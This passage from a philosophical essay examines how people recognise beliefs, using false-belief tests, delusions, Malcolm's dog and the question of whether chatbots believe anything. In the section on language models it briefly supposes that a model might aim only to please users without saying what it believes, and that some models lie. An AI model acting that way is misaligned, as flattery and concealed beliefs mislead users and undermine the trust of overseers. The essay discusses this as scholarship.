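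Culture seems to affect how people talk about beliefs more than whether they recognise them. Wellman and colleagues estimate that at an age when half of American children pass false-belief tests, about 69% of Australian and 40% of Japanese children would pass. Frith cites a study in which Japanese children were not late to pass if they could answer by pointing. When other Japanese children had to explain why a character looked for chocolate in the wrong place, they tended to mention where the chocolate was, or a promise, rather than what the character thought. The psychologist Hugo Mercier says the similarities are greater than the differences, since no culture explains why people eat apples by saying they hate apples.

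Heyes (2020) denies that newborn babies are blank slates, so the two sides are closer than the slogan about reading suggests. The comparison with games doesn't require a blank slate either, since Wittgenstein's learner could hardly go on in the right way unless some things already struck him as similar. Children seem to bring something like this sense of similarity to learning about beliefs, and to learn much of the rest through conversation.

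### Knowledge before belief

The tests are based on the assumption, which may be wrong, that belief is the basic thing to recognise. In *Knowledge before Belief* (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argue that people can recognise what others know before they can recognise what others believe, and without attributing beliefs to them. They cite evidence that other primates keep track of what others know but not of what they believe, that children understand knowledge earlier than belief, and that adults are quicker to answer questions about what somebody knows than about what he thinks. This would fit Williamson's view that knowledge is more basic than belief.

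deAlwis (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, describes one explanation, that we can usually see from people's actions what they want and know, but need harder inferences to work out what they believe. When Oru walks straight to the jetty on a clear evening, we need only notice that he has seen the boat, but in fog we have to think about how things look to him.

The ManyBabies 2 results are a problem for part of this argument, since toddlers didn't distinguish knowledge from ignorance as predicted. But the study used only one method, which has caused problems before. Even if Phillips and colleagues are right, children might learn about knowledge first without using it to understand belief, just as they can learn "puppy" before "dog".

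### One skill or several

People may also recognise more than one kind of belief. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, asked 383 American adults to read short stories. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from a charity. In one version, Adam cares most about the truth and holds that John is innocent because of the evidence. In the other, he holds this out of loyalty and would find it hard to accept strong evidence against John. Readers of the loyalty version were more likely to choose "believes" over "thinks" to describe Adam's attitude. They were also more likely to say that he "decided to believe" it, and less likely to find it natural to give his belief a probability. These differences remained when the researchers accounted for how certain Adam seemed.

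In a second experiment, 723 people compared pairs of speakers. When Alex said "I believe that there is alien life on earth" and Blaine said "I think that there is alien life on earth", participants expected Blaine to be more willing to follow the evidence. In the third, 740 people guessed which speaker had done something. They tended to pick the one who said "believe", whether the act was becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts or anonymously giving $1,000 to research on threats from aliens. This tendency was weaker for the donation, which would be wasted if there were no aliens. Vesga and colleagues think people tended to pick Alex for both acts because he sounds more certain.

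Vesga and colleagues conclude that people recognise two kinds of belief, one that is for getting things right and another that serves purposes such as loyalty. The effects were small, and in the first experiment most people chose "believes" for both versions of Adam. The researchers also say their experiments weren't designed to exclude other explanations. Perhaps people recognise only one kind of belief and think loyalty keeps Adam from revising his, much as Helton says of the man who can't accept that his friend is a thief.

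Vesga and colleagues reply that many people regard loyalty as a *good* reason for a belief rather than as interference with it. That doesn't seem enough to make a belief held out of loyalty a different kind of belief. A father is still playing chess when he plays badly for a good reason, such as letting his daughter win.

If there are two kinds of belief, "belief" might be like "jade", which names two different minerals, and each kind could have its own definition. Or there might be a gradual range between the two, as there is between competitive and playful games. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they asked people to choose between two descriptions and didn't test the cases in between. The results do fit Curry's suggestion that people attribute beliefs by several standards. A child learning to say what Adam believes may be learning whether to ask about his evidence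 or his friends in a given case.

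## Cases on which interpreters disagree

Adults agree about most of the beliefs they attribute to one another, but in some cases even philosophers and psychiatrists disagree, and they have had as much practice as anybody. This is a problem for anyone who says that we don't need a definition of belief because we recognise beliefs so well, since they have to say whether one side is wrong and how we could find out. The disagreement doesn't show that belief has no definition, because people can share a definition and disagree about whether something meets it.

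### Words that conflict with habits

Schwitzgebel uses the example of Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that no race is more intelligent than another. Yet she is a little surprised when a black student makes a clever remark, and he has to do more than a white student to convince her that he is talented.

Someone who goes by what Juliet says on reflection will conclude that she believes the races are equally intelligent, while someone who goes by her habits will conclude that she doesn't. We could also say that she has two contradictory beliefs, or that she believes the races are equally intelligent but also has a more automatic attitude, which the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an "alief".

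Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is in between believing and not believing, because she has only some of the dispositions that go with the belief. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he suggests that this matches how people judge. We say that somebody believes something when the dispositions are firmly present, deny it when they are firmly absent, and hesitate or disagree when they are mixed. He compares beliefs to personality traits. If a man is outgoing at every office party and silent at every family gathering, there may be nothing more to discover about whether he is an extravert.

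"In between" is a more useful answer than yes or no, provided we also say which dispositions Juliet has. But not every mixture is an in-between case. Joe denies that he has any beer and blocks the fridge door, yet he plainly believes there is beer in it. Schwitzgebel can excuse Joe's behaviour, since the dispositions hold only when nothing interferes, and Joe's stinginess interferes. Perhaps we should also excuse Juliet's surprise, as a reflex left over from her upbringing. To decide, we would need to know which of her dispositions matter most to belief, which is what interpreters disagree about.

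### Delusions

A patient with the Capgras delusion sincerely says that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, such as his wife, and keeps saying so whatever anyone tells him. But many of these patients go on living with the supposed impostor and never look for the missing person. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler noticed that hospital patients who claimed to be emperors or popes still did their ordinary chores.

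The philosopher Gregory Currie has proposed that some deluded patients imagine something and mistake this for believing it. The DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use, classes delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Flores also counts delusions as beliefs, but on the ground that patients have the capacity to respond to evidence.

Perhaps we shouldn't expect one answer for all delusions. One man with Capgras delusion attacks his wife as an "impostor", and another makes the "impostor" breakfast. The first seems to believe that his wife has been replaced, while the second is hard to classify. People can see this difference without a definition of belief. But to explain why the attack is better evidence of belief than the breakfast, we have to start saying what is characteristic of belief.

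### The dog and the oak tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this and stands with its paws on the oak, barking into the branches. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

In his 1982 paper *Rational Animals*, Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson also argues that a creature can't have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, and he sees no reason to credit the dog with these.

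The dog may not know that trees need water, which is a good reason to be careful about how we word its belief but a weak reason to deny that it has one. Small children also look for cats in trees without knowing this. We can say that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat is up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the tree.

Davidson also argues that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be false, and that this understanding requires language. But most three-year-olds expect Maxi to look in the drawer, and the Nicaraguan adults with few signs for thinking failed a similar test. If these children and adults really didn't understand false belief, Davidson's argument implies that they had no beliefs. We can be much more certain that they had beliefs than that having beliefs requires this understanding.

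The dog is therefore an easy case for someone who trusts recognition over definitions. Ordinary speakers agree about it, and their judgement conflicts only with a philosophical condition, which she can reject just as we would reject a definition of games that excluded chess.

### Looking at what a language model does

A language model is a program trained on a huge quantity of text to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the arguments about these systems and trace these arguments to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

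Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that most philosophers approach the question backwards, by choosing a theory of belief and checking whether a model fits it. A biologist finds some frogs and studies them without starting from a theory of what makes something a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask a Mandarin speaker to talk to her, though nobody has a complete theory of what speaking Mandarin is.

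Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that when somebody asks ChatGPT to name the French capital, it understands the question and correctly answers Paris. They then argue that whatever reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that whatever knows something believes it. They add that answering is an action, and that actions require intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans, but set aside whether it is conscious.

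They say they are not functionalists, because they treat a model's answers as *evidence* of beliefs and not as what having beliefs consists in. Finding Jones holding a knife over a corpse is good evidence that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be found the same way. Similarly, imagining a machine that talks as we do but has no mind shows only that the evidence could be misleading.

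Cappelen and Dever come very close to saying that we can recognise beliefs without defining them. They argue that we are good at telling which things have minds. They say that people almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object, and they would put our reliability well above 99%. The obvious counterexample is ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules, but they say it fooled people only briefly. One company vice-president who didn't know he was talking to it lost patience after four sentences.

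This record may not carry over to language models, because it comes from people, animals and refrigerators, none of which engineers built by training them on human writing. Similarly, a goldsmith who has handled only gold and lead may never make a mistake until somebody brings him iron pyrite. Cappelen and Dever answer that we don't seem to go by what kind of thing is in front of us, since we readily attribute thoughts to very strange creatures in fiction, but an author can simply tell us that a creature is thinking.

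### Necessary conditions and how to reject them

Many sceptics argue that models can't have beliefs because they lack something that belief requires. Cappelen and Dever call this the "Game of Lacks" and have two standard replies.

One reply is that belief doesn't require what models are said to lack, because some people or animals have beliefs without it. Murray Shanahan, for example, stressed that models don't share our "form of life". Cappelen and Dever doubt that all human beings share one, and people who live very differently from us still think and speak.

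The other reply is that belief does require what sceptics say models lack, but that models have it. Sceptics may say, for example, that a believer must be able to respond to new evidence. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that they had picked a marble at random from a bag of 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that it was small, ChatGPT's confidence fell to zero.

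They also reverse sceptical arguments. Suppose we think that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that the murderer must own a gun and Smith doesn't. If we have Smith's signed confession and the objector has only a hunch about the gun, we should conclude that Smith owns a gun. Likewise, they argue, if answering questions requires understanding language, and we can see that ChatGPT answers questions, we should conclude that it understands language.

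These replies work against sceptics who rely on a single condition, but less well if beliefs form a family. A game can lack an opponent, a winner, skill or rules, but an activity that lacks all of these probably isn't a game. In the same way, showing that some believers lack a body, others lack language and others ignore evidence doesn't show that something could lack all the typical features of believers and still believe. The argument about Smith's gun also depends on the confession being good evidence, and a sceptic who doubts that ChatGPT understands the question will doubt that it is really answering.

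### Representing and believing

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) reject the quick argument that language models have beliefs because they know things. We can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. A model might likewise carry information without knowing anything.

They then grant that some states inside a model represent the world, but argue that these might still not be beliefs. Imagining also represents, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Like Shah and Velleman, they hold that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.

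In pre-training, the first stage of training, engineers adjust a model only to predict text. A state that helps with this does its job even if it misrepresents the world. For example, a false but simple picture might make text easier to predict. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only pre-training has no beliefs. But engineers usually then adjust chatbots so that people rate their answers highly. If people reward true answers, the model's states may acquire truth as their standard and become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that giving a model a camera, or training it on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect.

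Cappelen and Dever think pre-training is enough to give a model the aim of truth, because most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things. But pre-training also rewards a model for predicting their mistakes.

Hofweber and colleagues say that for a model to have beliefs, it isn't enough that its training text happens to be true. Suppose two teams train identical models on the same true sentences, but one team chose the sentences because they were true and the other chose true ones by accident. The models would give the same answers and respond to evidence in the same way, but on this view only the first team's model would have beliefs. Anyone who attributes beliefs to predict or explain behaviour will find it hard to see why this difference should matter.

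Hofweber and colleagues also offer a formula for how strongly a model believes a proposition. We ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities that the model gives to all the ways of saying yes, which we can call *a*, and to all the ways of saying no, which we can call *d*. The strength of belief is

a / (a + d).

One formula measures how strongly a model believes *p* by dividing the probability it gives to assent by the total it gives to assent and dissent. If a model gives 0.72 to assent, 0.08 to dissent and 0.20 to evasive answers, it believes *p* with strength 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. The formula is informative because we can apply it without the notion of belief. But it is said to measure belief only if the model has beliefs, and to fail for models that lie. The same old problem arises with people, since a hotel owner may assure his guests that the sharks never bite without believing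 it.

### Testing theories one at a time

Whereas Cappelen and Dever start with observations, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start with existing theories and ask which of their conditions models meet. They find strong evidence that models represent things. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a second, small program to classify each of the board's 64 squares as black, white or empty from the first model's internal activity alone. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

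Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models act as believers do. Programs built on language models can now carry out long software projects, dividing them into steps, running tests and changing the plan when something fails. An interpretationist can easily describe this in terms of beliefs and desires. But users set the goals, many of these programs begin each session with no memory of the last, and training may leave them with a mix of tendencies rather than a unified set of aims.

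They think the most serious difficulty is that a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the model has one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. They don't choose between these explanations.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, warn against making too much of isolated failures. Models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than letter by letter. People make systematic mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues think that our ordinary practice gives us a reason to attribute beliefs to models, though further evidence could outweigh it.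 They think we should be more careful about attributing consciousness.

In the strawberry example, someone who sees only the wrong answer may underrate the model, and someone who sees only fluent answers may overrate it. Knowing how the model works improves the judgement in both cases.

### Speaking of belief with a qualification

Schwitzgebel holds that whether something believes depends only on its "surface", not on its brain or its program. Since he counts feelings as part of the surface, a machine with no conscious experience could be an in-between believer at best. He doubts that people will soon agree about which machines are conscious.

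In the meantime, he proposes that we speak of *belief\**, which requires only the right behaviour and the dispositions behind it. Roughly, a language model believes\* something if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions, and does all this stably unless given contrary evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt, so it had no belief\* about this. It did better with common knowledge such as the capital of France. Newer models make fewer such slips, so they should have more beliefs\*.

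Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk and say without qualification that machines "think". Suppose someone moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot comes back and goes to the old drawer. The case parallels that of Maxi and his chocolate, and we will naturally say that the robot thinks the pills are still there. Schwitzgebel suggests that this may in time simply be what "thinks" means.

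Chalmers makes a similar proposal in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says that the models we talk to have *quasi-beliefs*, and that something has a quasi-belief if its behaviour lets us interpret it as having the belief. This lets people discuss what a model will do without first agreeing whether it really believes anything. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, although it seems different in kind from a modern model. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

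Congdon is right that the new word "quasi-belief" postpones this question. His account of quasi-belief, like the interpretationists' condition, uses the notion of belief, so people who disagree about how to interpret Juliet would also disagree about her quasi-beliefs.

### If there is no fact of the matter

One response to all these disagreements is that sometimes there is no fact about which interpreter is right. Schwitzgebel says this about Juliet, and Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that models are too unlike existing minds for our concepts to give a definite answer.

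Such cases are a minor problem for someone who claims only that the *concept* of belief is primitive, because a concept can have borderline cases whether or not it has a definition. A puppy is a young dog, but there is no exact day on which it stops being a puppy. This theorist should still prefer to say that beliefs form a family, because she can then explain what makes a case borderline. Juliet's case is borderline because she says the right things and makes the right inferences but has the wrong expectations. If all that beliefs have in common is that they are beliefs, as McGinn suggests about lines, this theorist can say only that Juliet's state is sort of a belief.

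Juliet's case is a much bigger problem for someone who thinks that believing is an irreducible relation. On a dispositional view, Juliet can be in between because she has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. An irreducible relation doesn't consist in dispositions, so she can't be in between in this way. Even if the relation comes in degrees, as charge does, a middling degree wouldn't describe Juliet, who is quite sure when she argues and doubtful when she marks essays. A defender of the relation will probably have to say that Juliet either has the belief or lacks it, though there may be nothing she could say, do or feel that would show which.

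### Drawing a boundary for a purpose

Wittgenstein allowed that we can draw a boundary round games when we need one, and we can do the same for belief. The DSM-5 draws one for doctors, and Schwitzgebel draws one with his notion of belief\* for people who need to predict what a robot will do.

Drawing a boundary like this answers a different question from the one people were arguing about, which is harmless if they remember the difference. If a robot believes\* that the corridor is clear, we can expect it to roll down the corridor, but we can't conclude that it will feel surprised when it hits a trolley or that it deserves blame. People who drop the asterisk may draw these conclusions anyway.

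Someone who thinks the concept is primitive can accept any number of such boundaries, but a really successful one would count against her view. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* mention other beliefs\*, but Lewis's method can remove the circularity, and Schwitzgebel says that ideally it could do so for belief. If conditions of this kind matched our considered judgements in all the clear cases, it would be hard to deny that belief has an informative definition. Her best reply is Schwitzgebel's own point that nobody can list all the relevant dispositions, because ordinary people think of new ones as they go along. For example, a woman who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off a suitor.

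### Looking for an underlying kind

Chemists can tell a goldsmith that the yellow lump he bought is pyrite. Perhaps scientists will likewise discover what the clear cases of belief have in common, and use that to decide the disputed cases of Juliet, the dog and the chatbot.

If scientists discovered what believing consists in, the concept of belief would still be undefined, just as the Roman goldsmith's concept of gold was. But believing wouldn't be an irreducible relation. We would also have less authority in recognising beliefs, because an expert could overrule everybody who thinks that the dog believes the cat is up the oak.

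Goldstein and Levinstein think the question about models is easier for someone who takes beliefs to be inner representations than for an interpretationist, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have only limited evidence from its behaviour. But researchers still have to know what to look for. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method in which they first write down the typical roles of beliefs, desires and intentions, then count an internal state as a belief if it plays the role of a belief and neither of the others. According to the paper, current tools probably cannot do this reliably. Even with better tools, researchers would still have to write down the role of belief first.

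There might also be several underlying kinds, as there are with jade. Schwitzgebel argues that we wouldn't care. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and your friend Jordan would do, think and feel all the same things but has a quite different internal structure. Scientists might say that only Trina *believes* it and that Jordan "schmelieves" it. When buying them birthday presents, you would want a word for what they have in common, and he thinks "believe" is already that word.

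That is convincing for Trina and Jordan because they are alike in every way that matters to a friend, but less so for a chatbot that has resembled us in conversations so far. Pyrite looks like gold until somebody heats it. Similarly, a chatbot may stop resembling us in situations nobody has tried, and we may be able to predict how it will behave there from its inner structure.

### Would a definition settle these cases?

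The earlier attempts to define belief all suggest conditions that we can apply to the disputed cases. They don't agree with one another.

| Proposed condition | Juliet | Capgras patient who makes the "impostor" breakfast | Dog at the oak | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere assent | Met | Met | Not met | Depends on whether it can be sincere |
| Readiness to act on it | Partly met | Mostly not met | Met | Met in text, and more widely if it controls tools |
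| Capacity to revise it in the light of evidence | Probably met | Disputed | Probably met | Met within a conversation |
| Truth as the standard of correctness | Met | Met if he isn't just imagining | Probably met | Perhaps met after further training |

We could call one row the definition, but we would need a reason to choose it. The usual reason is that a definition gives the right answers about cases, as when we test Suits's definition against ring-a-ring-a-roses. This test works for clear cases, but we can't use it to choose between rows if they differ only about cases on which we already disagree.

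But conditions for belief have an advantage over recognition alone. If two people disagree about whether a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France, Cappelen and Dever can only tell them to look again and consider whether they have a good reason for doubt. If the two agree that a belief should normally survive a change of wording, they can ask the chatbot for the capital in fifty different ways and count the answers. They don't need necessary and sufficient conditions, only a typical feature of belief that both accept. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, similarly says that "belief" is most at home in making sense of embodied creatures that act differently because of what they find out about the world, and that we need less caution in using the word as artificial systems acquire more of these capacities.
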